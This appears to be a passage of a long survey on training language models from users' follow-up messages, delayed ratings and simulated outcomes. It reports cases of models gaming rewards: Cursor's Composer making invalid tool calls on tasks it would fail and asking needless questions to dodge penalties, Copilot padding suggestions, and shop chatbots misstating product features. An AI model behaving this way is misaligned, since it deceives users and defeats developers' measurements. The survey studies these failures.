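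A user's next message is a follow-up signal that developers can collect without asking for a rating. Its value depends on what the user has found out by the time she replies.

### From a reply to a training example

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. After the opening request, about 55% of messages made a new request, 36% retried the same request with some feedback on the response, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and fewer than 2% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, perhaps because people who had got what they wanted had already left.

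Turning these messages into training data usually takes three steps:

1. **Detect the feedback.** A language model reads the conversation and decides which messages comment on a response.
2. **Assign it to a response.** Researchers normally choose the response just before the message, although users sometimes mean an earlier one.
3. **Build an example.** The simplest option is to label the response good or bad. Alternatively, a model rewrites the response to meet the complaint. The rewrite can then serve as a target to imitate, or as the chosen response in a preference pair with the original.

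Automatic detection of feedback is unreliable. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in them. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. The 61% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own count that about 83% of the follow-ups contained feedback, since flagging messages at random should have been right more often. The figures are therefore more useful as evidence that detection is difficult than for measuring how difficult it is.

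Building the training example can also go wrong. Suppose a model is told about the new seal and rewrites response A to blame a hose instead. The original prompt didn't mention the seal, so a model trained to answer that prompt with the rewrite would learn to blame the hose for everyone, including people whose seals are old and dirty. It would be better to train the model to ask about the seal.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address this by splitting each user message into parts. A part counts as a fix if every valid answer to the original request needed it, such as a factual correction. It counts as a refinement if it suits only some situations, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. Anything else, such as a request for an unrelated poem, carries no information about the earlier response. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sorted feedback from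 real conversations this way, 19% of the parts were fixes, 43% were refinements and 38% were neither. Li and colleagues train the model to apply fixes by default, and a separate component to decide when to use a refinement.

### Scoring the same words twice

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the detection step nor the rewrite. It is a form of self-distillation in which one model is both student and teacher. Only the teacher's prompt includes the user's follow-up, described as a future message that should guide the answer.

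The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the original response one token at a time and calculates how probable each token was, first without the follow-up and then with it. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the response, $o$ is the user's follow-up, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $y_{<i}$ is everything in the response before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a token. If the follow-up makes a token more probable, $A_i$ is positive and training makes the model more likely to write that token in future. If the follow-up makes it less probable, $A_i$ is negative and training has the opposite effect.

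In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she had asked for YES or NO only. To use invented numbers, suppose that adding the complaint to the model's input raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers the probability of the comma from 0.60 to 0.03. The log-ratio for "YES" is log(0.90/0.80), or about +0.12, so training reinforces it slightly. The log-ratio for the comma is about −3.0, so training strongly discourages the model from continuing after "YES". The words after the comma may get smaller penalties, because the calculation treats everything before them as already written. A single bad rating for the whole response would have penalised the correct "YES" as well.

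An unrelated follow-up should have little effect, since it gives the model no reason to change its earlier answer. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the log-ratios were close to zero throughout. In some other cases they were slightly positive, so the method can treat a change of subject as mild approval.

#### Gains on benchmarks

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table gives that model's scores.

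| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and selecting conversations that contained feedback helped. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. The other two models, both versions of Olmo 3, mostly improved slightly.

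Language models judged the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard responses by reading them, so those scores are also a kind of immediate rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases the reward that the user's replies reflect. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses follow-ups to personalise a model, starts from a similar premise and defines this reward as the user's subjective satisfaction. It assumes that people who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a next response they will like better. Even users who correctly judge which response they will like better can be wrong about how to stop a leak.

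#### Few safeguards against bad feedback

The method cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they don't report testing this. They also call for transparency, consent and rules on how developers use people's conversations.

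The model can change quickly. In an experiment with simulated users who wanted short, casual answers, a judging model preferred the trained version more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. This speed is convenient for personalisation, but a user with bad intentions could also benefit from it. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

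### When complaints helped and when they hurt

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They took conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people go to compare models, and had GPT-4o-mini write better responses. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these responses, using 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

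| Responses used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers to the same requests, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

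Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but the worst of the three training options on the long ones. With LMSYS conversations, it again lowered both WildBench scores, but it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score and left Mistral's unchanged.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. The washing-machine rewrite has the same problem, because it answers a question containing a detail the user hadn't yet given. Another comparison, using LMSYS conversations, fits this explanation. A reward model given only the original request rated the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint.

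Using only whether the feedback was positive or negative didn't reliably help either. This training raised Mistral's scores but lowered Vicuna's on WildBench, and left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged. These results show that a message can contain real feedback and still make poor training data. They don't directly contradict the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who used newer models and a method that can penalise part of a response.

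#### Filtering real conversations

Jin and colleagues had more success with rewrites. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise responses that had drawn feedback, then used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the revisions. The training also included a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from past conversations. For requests that drew no feedback, a separate version generated 64 responses and used a reward model to pick the ones that best matched this summary. In a study with ten human judges, the model trained on rewrites beat the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

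Much of that success depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and removed other low-quality examples. Training on rewrites raised the model's win rate on real users' requests by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 points without them. The first filter relies on a reward model, so it brings immediate ratings back into a method meant to improve on them.

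Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama to avoid training on GPT outputs. They kept the users' messages, so some complaints were about responses that were no longer in the data.

The researchers had no suitable real conversations for reasoning tasks, so they simulated users who pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already marked the mistakes that the simulated users pointed out, and a real student would often miss them.

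Simulated users are generally easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and usable for correcting the response. The feedback passed on 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% with real users. The gap was nearly as wide after they matched the tasks by type (96.7% against 54.0%). Results from simulated users may therefore overstate what a developer could gain from ordinary chat logs.

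### Rewarding where the conversation leads

A rater who wants an answer now may mark response B down for asking about the puddle first, even if the question leads to a better answer two messages later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each response by the conversation that follows it. Their reward is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the response, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ takes the average over continuations. To estimate it, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. $R^*$ then adds a score for success at the task to a judging model's score for engagement, and subtracts a penalty for length. The success score compares the final result with a known good one, for instance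 by testing the code or checking the answer to a maths problem.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response gives code immediately, but the code does things the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The other response asks about the user's requirements first. A judging model that rated only immediate helpfulness scored the code higher, but that response led to a wrong solution. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the questions, which led to a program that passed every test.

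Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and its accuracy in maths was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%.

They then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or the trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original. People using the trained model rated the quality of their document 9 or 10 out of 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the original. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. It had also learned to ask unnecessary questions. In a separate test on unambiguous questions, it answered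 directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original.

Participants rated their documents as soon as they finished, and nobody checked whether a personal statement got its writer a place on a course. The reward covers several future turns, but nothing after the conversation ends. With washing-machine advice, there is also no known good answer to compare with the final response, so a developer would need another way to score success.

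### Signals from people who are still reading

Some signals arrive before the user's next message. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 online workers asked language models about unfamiliar topics while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through their webcams, roughly where they were looking. Reward models that used only the text correctly predicted about 55% of the time which of two responses a worker preferred. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The mouse data was especially informative for long responses, where people had to scroll.

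Eye and hand movements could supply far more data than thumbs, which Chang and colleagues say only 1–3% of users press. But they predict the same judgement that a thumbs-up records. The movements occurred while people were reading, before they could have acted on what they read. The workers also knew little about their topics, so their close attention to a paragraph didn't show that it was true.

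### Thanks for a failure

A follow-up message can reveal only what the user knows when she sends it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how much this matters by training small language models every night on the tasks they appeared to have done well that day. A separate model judged success from the simulated user's reaction, without seeing the result.

In the first setting, an online shop, the simulated users' reactions depended on whether the assistant had bought the right product. An early version of the judge scored polite goodbyes as approval. One user thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left with nothing, and the judge gave that reaction its top score. Three of five training runs collapsed after the first night, after learning from one to three such failures each, and their assistants almost entirely stopped buying. Kongsilp then had the judge first check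 whether the user's message gave a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of five new runs did nearly as well as runs trained on true outcomes, but then they gradually got worse.

In the second setting, customer service, simulated customers asked for changes to flights and orders but couldn't see the company's database. The improved judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the examples it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Reading reactions more accurately can't solve this, because the customers were satisfied. The experiments used simulated users and very small models, so the 80% is not an estimate for commercial assistants, but a real traveller who believes a false booking confirmation would presumably thank the assistant too.

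Silence is harder to interpret. The woman with the washing machine may say nothing because the leak has stopped, because she has called a technician, or because she hasn't tried the advice yet. Kongsilp's improved judge ignores silence, which is cautious but leaves little to learn from. In an earlier experiment, a rule that identified the simulated shoppers' explicit verdicts without error yielded at most seven usable examples per run in two weeks. The average final score was 41.6 out of 100, compared with 63.2 for training on true outcomes.

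A developer who treated silence as approval would have more data, but would also reward advice that failed without anyone noticing. If the user reported a wet floor a week later, she might well do so in a new conversation. Methods that use only the next message wouldn't connect her report to the response that caused the problem.

### Tasks where the reply includes a result

The user's next message can contain an outcome when the user can act on the response immediately and see what happens. The clearest case is debugging, where a programmer runs the assistant's code in her project and returns two minutes later with an error message. Her reply is close to a delayed rating because it describes what the code did. The same applies to a spreadsheet formula, a command that should free up disk space, or instructions for connecting a printer.

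An assistant that acts through software can receive such results without the user's help. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on whatever follows each action, including the user's reply, tool output, and changes in a terminal or on the screen. That would include errors like the one from the booking tool.

Even in debugging, people have more reason to report failures than successes. If the code works, the programmer may ask for the next function, and a detector would classify that as a new request. The test result also covers only what she tried, so the programmer who tested `open_report` could have sincerely thanked the assistant weeks before anyone discovered the function's fault.

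## Rating again after the outcome is known

A programmer can send back an error message within minutes, but the woman with the washing machine may need a week to find out whether her floor stays dry. By then the conversation is over, so a developer who wants to know what happened has to ask her. Her answer would be a delayed rating, and it could reflect things nobody could have known when reading response A.

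### A second rating two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, an extension for the Chrome browser that asks people to rate the same conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini twice. It works in four steps:

1. **Sorting.** A language model decides whether the conversation belongs to one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel, shopping, homework or relationships.
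2. **First rating.** If it does, a pop-up asks the user to score the response on five-point scales for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness.
3. **Matching.** BITE compares the emails that the user later opens in Gmail with the conversation, looking for a related event such as a hotel booking.
4. **Second rating.** When an email matches, BITE shows the user the original exchange, asks whether it influenced her decision, and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

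BITE matches an email to a conversation if the two are on the same topic and share enough words. The number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either, must exceed 0.5. An email with 100 distinct words can't score above 0.25 against a conversation with 400, even if the conversation contains all of them, so a short booking confirmation would rarely match a long chat. A match also doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge.

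Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which (39%) received both ratings. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. Roughly 69% of the conversations were about homework, 10% about shopping and 6% about travel.

| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
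| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Most changes were for the worse (a higher harmfulness score means the user saw more harm). One participant emailed ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues and lowered the rating after one of them replied that the policy had been repealed. Another read several research papers after a conversation about a school project and raised the scores for relevance and accuracy.

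#### What eight people can establish

Trust was the only quality with a statistically significant change. The researchers tested five qualities and report no correction for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.01, so the change in trust could easily be due to chance.

The p-values also seem to come from comparing participants rather than conversations. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, and a test that treated them as independent would have given a p-value far below 0.068. Comparing participants is sensible because one person's ratings tend to be alike, but it leaves a sample of eight people.

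Nobody rated a conversation again without a matching email, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of being asked twice. Ratings near the top of a five-point scale have more room to fall than to rise, so even careless second ratings would tend to be lower. The repeated questions also made one participant more aware of how readily the model agreed with her, and she became more critical of its praise. The researchers didn't measure outcomes independently, so they can't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate than the first.

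The study shows that people will rate real conversations twice during ordinary use, and that their answers can change within two days. These results justify a larger study, but they are not enough to estimate how much immediate ratings overstate the value of advice.

### Measuring what people do with code

Makers of coding tools can observe what users do with a suggestion without asking them anything. Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change and inserts it if she presses the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these choices. In his simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

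$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher in relative terms. If usage was otherwise the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. But pressing Tab is still an immediate rating, since the programmer has read the suggestion and not yet run it.

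Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit. In a trial, an updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The company doesn't publish the reward formula or say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

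Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting these examples as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was dropping steeply and changed the reward.

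Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because they are trying to get work done and notice when a model fails them. This is a fair point about a model that stops editing, but it is less reassuring about a security fault like the one in `open_report`, which could stay in a satisfied user's code for months.

Augment, another maker of coding tools, estimates that learning from what programmers do in their editors improved its model as much as doubling the model's size or using ten times more fine-tuning data (Dong, 2024, *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*).

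#### Code that users keep for five minutes

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tried to maximise the acceptance rate for Copilot, another coding assistant, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that users accept and don't delete soon afterwards.

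*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's researchers count the characters of an accepted suggestion that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. They use these counts to check that a new model is no worse than the old one. The training reward comes instead from a language model that reads each suggestion and judges it good or bad.

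The two measures can give different results. In the second phase of the project, five of the ten candidate models led to significantly fewer retained characters after five minutes than the system they were meant to replace. The researchers also had a language model predict how users would receive suggestions. Candidates with more favorable predicted reception tended to have fewer dismissed suggestions, but they didn't consistently have more retained characters. Each of these comparisons covers at most ten experiments, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction.

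Retained characters are also an imperfect goal. The measure is a total, so a model can raise it by suggesting more text even if users delete a larger share. GitHub reports that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong suggestions padded with comments until the company added a penalty. Five minutes is far too short to expose most of the faults that appear after code is accepted.

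The table compares the delays.

| System | Signal | When it arrives | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | User accepts or rejects a suggestion | Immediately | Training |
| Cursor Composer | User's response to an edit | Usually within an hour | Training |
| GitHub Copilot | Characters that users keep | 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance | Comparing models |
| BITE | Second rating | About two days later | Research only |

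There appears to be no public account of an assistant trained on delayed human ratings. BITE does not train a model. Composer comes closest, but it learns from behaviour soon after an edit, and only in programming. A developer could have trained on delayed ratings without publishing the work.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model's advice turns out well more often than the old model's. She gives each model to a random group of users and later asks how things went. If the true rates are 60% and 55%, the number of outcomes she needs in each group is about

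$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.60 and $p_2$ is 0.55. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. She therefore needs about 1,530 outcomes per group. If only 39% of conversations yield a follow-up, as in BITE, getting that many outcomes takes about 3,900 conversations per group.

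BITE's participants each provided about nine follow-ups in two weeks. At that rate, 345 people could supply the 3,060 outcomes for both groups. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100, or roughly $5 to $11 per follow-up, so the total cost would be $14,000 to $34,000, a small expense for a company that trains large models.

The calculation assumes that conversations are independent. If each person uses only one of the models, and outcomes for the same person have a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the number of outcomes needed rises to about 2,750 per group. Detecting a gap of two and a half points instead of five would also take roughly four times as many cases.

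Training a model on follow-up ratings would take far more data than comparing two finished models. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and that many follow-ups at BITE's rates would cost between $1.5 million and $3.3 million. The follow-ups also wouldn't form preference pairs, because a user normally acts on one response and nobody learns what would have happened with the other. A developer would need a method that learns from single ratings, such as KTO, which Williams and colleagues used.

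### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

Economists who study job training face a similar delay, because its effect on a career takes years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed combining several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome, which they called the surrogate index. In a California job-training experiment, they found that employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

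A developer could apply the method to the washing machine in three steps. She first takes a group of past users whom she followed for six months. Among those whose floor was dry after a week, 80% had a good outcome at six months, meaning a working machine and no damage to the floor. Among those whose floor was still wet, 30% did. She then gives the old and new models to random groups and checks the floors after one week. With the old model 50% are dry, and with the new one 60% are. Finally, she converts these figures into predicted outcomes:

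- Old model: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%
- New model: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

After one week, she has an estimate of the six-month difference. She also needs fewer cases, because the difference in dry floors is ten points rather than five. About 385 users per group would be enough to detect it, if the past figures are reliable.

The key assumption is that the choice of model affects the late outcome only through the early measures. In symbols,

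$$P(Y \mid S, \text{new model}) = P(Y \mid S, \text{old model})$$

where $Y$ is the late outcome and $S$ is the set of early measures. Once the developer knows whether the floor was dry after a week, knowing which model gave the advice must not help her predict what happens at six months. The relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be the same for new users as for past ones.

The assumption would fail if the new model kept floors dry by recommending a cheap sealant that stops working after a month. Perhaps only 60% of its dry floors would then lead to a good outcome. The new model's true rate of good outcomes would be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%, below the old model's 55%, but the index would still predict 60%.

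Using the index as a training reward makes this failure more likely, because a model can raise its score by improving the early measure without improving the outcome. GitHub's experience with acceptance rates is a small example. A developer can limit the damage by including several early measures, following a random sample of users until the outcome is known, and recalculating the index whenever the model changes. Immediate satisfaction would be a poor measure on its own, since a false promise can raise it without changing the result.

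### What caused the result

The floor may be dry because the woman followed the advice or because her brother replaced a hose. A developer can't tell which happened for a single user, but can randomly assign models to users and compare the groups, as Microsoft's researchers do with Copilot users.

Comparisons without random assignment can be misleading. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that the most important predictors of whether a programmer accepts a suggestion were the version of the code editor and the share of past suggestions the programmer had accepted. A model could therefore have a high acceptance rate because its users accept nearly everything.

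Randomising whole models shows which one gives better results, but not which replies were responsible. To find out whether asking a question first helps, a developer could have the same model ask a random half of users about the puddle and answer the rest immediately. She could also ask people which parts of the advice they used. One BITE participant followed a travel plan's suggestions for hotels and sights but changed its schedule, so a single rating of the trip would be little evidence of how good the suggested schedule was.

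### People who don't answer

In BITE, 111 of the 182 conversations had no second rating. Some may not have led to an email, and participants also used chatbots on their phones, which the extension couldn't record. A follow-up system could lose unhappy users in particular, because people may stop using an assistant after its advice fails.

If 60% of outcomes are good, and half of the people with good outcomes reply but only a quarter of those with bad ones, 75% of the replies the developer receives will report good outcomes. Asking more people would make her estimate more precise, but it would still be about 15 percentage points too high.

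A low response rate left wide uncertainty in Microsoft's survey of Copilot users. The researchers wrote to about 200 very active users of the new model, and 25 replied. Three said that suggestions had improved, and 22 noticed no difference. The share of all those contacted who noticed an improvement could be anywhere from about 1.5%, if none of the others did, to about 89%, if all of them did. The researchers therefore don't treat the survey as evidence about users in general.

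A model can also exploit missing answers. Both of Composer's tricks produced cases that Cursor didn't score as failures. Similarly, a model trained on delayed ratings could learn to give advice whose failures people don't report, for instance because they are embarrassed or the failure comes after the survey.

The best remedy is to choose a small random sample of conversations in advance and try hard to reach every user in it, with reminders, payment and perhaps a phone call. Replies from 90% of 500 people would be more informative than replies from 12% of 50,000. The developer can then calculate best and worst cases for the remaining 10%, as in the Copilot example.

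### When a good decision turns out badly

Even a user who replies honestly may judge the advice by how things happened to turn out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions, including one by a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything the doctor had known, but they rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, though outcomes had affected their own.

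Ratings of the plan to keep the washing machine until November could show the same bias. A user whose machine lasted might praise the plan, and one whose machine failed in October might call it foolish, even though both received the same reasonable estimate of the odds. In a single case, the second rating could therefore reflect the quality of the advice less accurately than the first.

Luck matters less over many cases. If a plan works 80% of the time, 100 users will usually report between 72 and 88 successes, which is enough to distinguish it from a plan that works half the time. The bias is more serious when a developer draws conclusions from a few memorable failures, or when angry users lower their ratings by much more than the harm from the failure justifies.

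A developer can reduce the problem by asking about facts separately from opinions. The user can report whether the machine lasted and what the repair cost, which she knows better than anyone. Someone who hasn't seen the result can judge whether the advice was reasonable given what the assistant had been told.

### Access to people's lives

BITE has to read a user's email to detect a booking. It also records which websites she visits, the times of her visits, and the page titles. The browsing record stays on her computer. When BITE prompts her for a second rating, it shows her the period between the conversation and the email and gives her the option to share her browsing from that period. She can refuse each time.

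Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Eight volunteers who agreed to install the extension are likely to be more relaxed about privacy than most people. Participants who share their email also can't consent on behalf of the people who wrote to them.

Asking users how things turned out is usually less intrusive than monitoring what happens to them. An assistant could offer to check back in a week, then ask one question about the result. The developer would lose the automatic link to a later event and get fewer answers, but she wouldn't need access to anyone's inbox. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for sensitive subjects such as a family quarrel.

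### Results that arrive after the model has gone

By the time a rating arrived 44 hours after a conversation, Cursor could have released eight newer versions of Composer. This matters for training as well as evaluation. Jain explains that the method used for Tab works only on suggestions from the current model, because once training changes the model, earlier suggestions no longer represent its behaviour.

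Old results are still useful for training a reward model, which learns to score responses regardless of which model wrote them. A warning about mixing bleach and vinegar is just as valuable if it came from last year's model. The scores become less reliable as new models write responses unlike the old ones, so the developer needs to keep collecting new outcomes. Until those arrive, she can estimate them from early measurements with a surrogate index. She could also keep an old model available to a small random group, as a fixed baseline for comparing outcomes that take a long time to appear.

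### Proposals for longer measurement

Three position papers from 2026 argue that developers should track what happens to users over time. Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward models for outcomes such as less regret and sustained progress towards a person's goals. They point out that established questionnaires already measure several of these outcomes, and propose evaluating the whole course of someone's conversations rather than individual replies.

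Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for measures of how people change, datasets that follow conversations over long periods, and training methods that use both. They recommend treating the model as an intervention, like a drug in a trial, and measuring its effects on people. But they warn that long trials lose participants, attract unusual volunteers, and may change the behaviour of people who know researchers are watching.

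A language model could reduce the burden by estimating a person's questionnaire score from her messages. Mitchell and colleagues support more work on this but consider such estimates weak unless researchers validate them carefully. A developer who rewarded a model for raising the estimated score could also end up with users who write more cheerfully but feel no better.

Denton and colleagues are concerned with harms that build up over many conversations. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first, then gradually lost some of their expertise. Each answer could have been correct, and the specialists could have rated it highly both that day and a month later. To detect the loss, someone would have to test the specialists' judgement at intervals without the assistant.

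## Showing raters a simulated outcome

Second ratings take days or weeks to arrive, and some advice, such as a cleaning recipe that releases chlorine gas, is too dangerous to test by letting people follow it. With simulated hindsight, a language model could instead predict what would happen if the woman with the washing machine followed the advice she received, and the developer could show that prediction to a rater before asking for a rating.

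Liang and colleagues built a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), around showing raters a simulated outcome. They first presented it at a workshop in 2024, and a later version appeared in the findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

### From a conversation to a preference label

RLHS adds two steps between the conversation and the rating. In the simulated shop, it works like this:

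1. **Conversation.** A simulated customer asks the shop's chatbot about three products. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than the chatbot, plays the customer.
2. **Decision.** The customer buys one of the products or nothing. The model reasons about the choice first, and the researchers then use the probabilities it gives to the four options.
3. **Outcome.** A world model predicts what follows, such as whether the television that arrives has 8K resolution.
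4. **Rating.** The customer compares this shop with a second one, where she had a different conversation, and picks the one with the more satisfactory service.
5. **Training.** Her choice labels a preference pair. The researchers use the pairs to train a reward model for PPO, or train the chatbot on them directly with DPO.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices the customer made without learning any outcome. The simulation affects only the labels, so the finished chatbot doesn't need a simulator when it talks to real customers.

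Simulation can supply far more labels than follow-ups with real users. The researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs for each chatbot, and a full set took more than two days to produce on a few graphics cards. In BITE, eight participants gave a second rating 71 times in two weeks.

### The customer who needs an 8K television

In one test conversation, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the product details. Television A costs $1,860 and has 8K, B costs $1,010 with no resolution listed, and C costs $1,438 and has 8K.

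The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that B had 8K and was the cheapest, so she bought B. The one trained with hindsight recommended C, and she bought that.

Liang and colleagues score her true utility by a fixed rule:

- If she buys nothing, it is 0.
- If the product lacks the feature she needs, it is −1.
- If the product has the feature and she doesn't mind the price, it is 1.
- If the product has the feature and she wants the lowest price, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

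Television C therefore scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, and A would have scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. If B turns out to lack 8K, it scores −1, which is worse than buying nothing.

#### Partial and oracle hindsight

The researchers tried two levels of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some of the facts, mainly whether the product she bought meets her needs. With oracle hindsight, she learns all the facts, including those about the products she didn't buy. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, because people seldom find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

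Partial hindsight can also allow a different kind of misleading answer. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them and cost $950, B had them and cost $770, and C cost $584 with no information about its racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only A was suitable. She bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so nothing she learned afterwards would have made her complain. But she had paid $180 too much, for a utility of 0.81.

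People who give follow-up ratings after a real outcome may also not know how an alternative would have turned out. For example, a woman who replaces her leaking washing machine and finds the floor dry may never learn that a new hose would have fixed the old one.

### How far ahead to simulate

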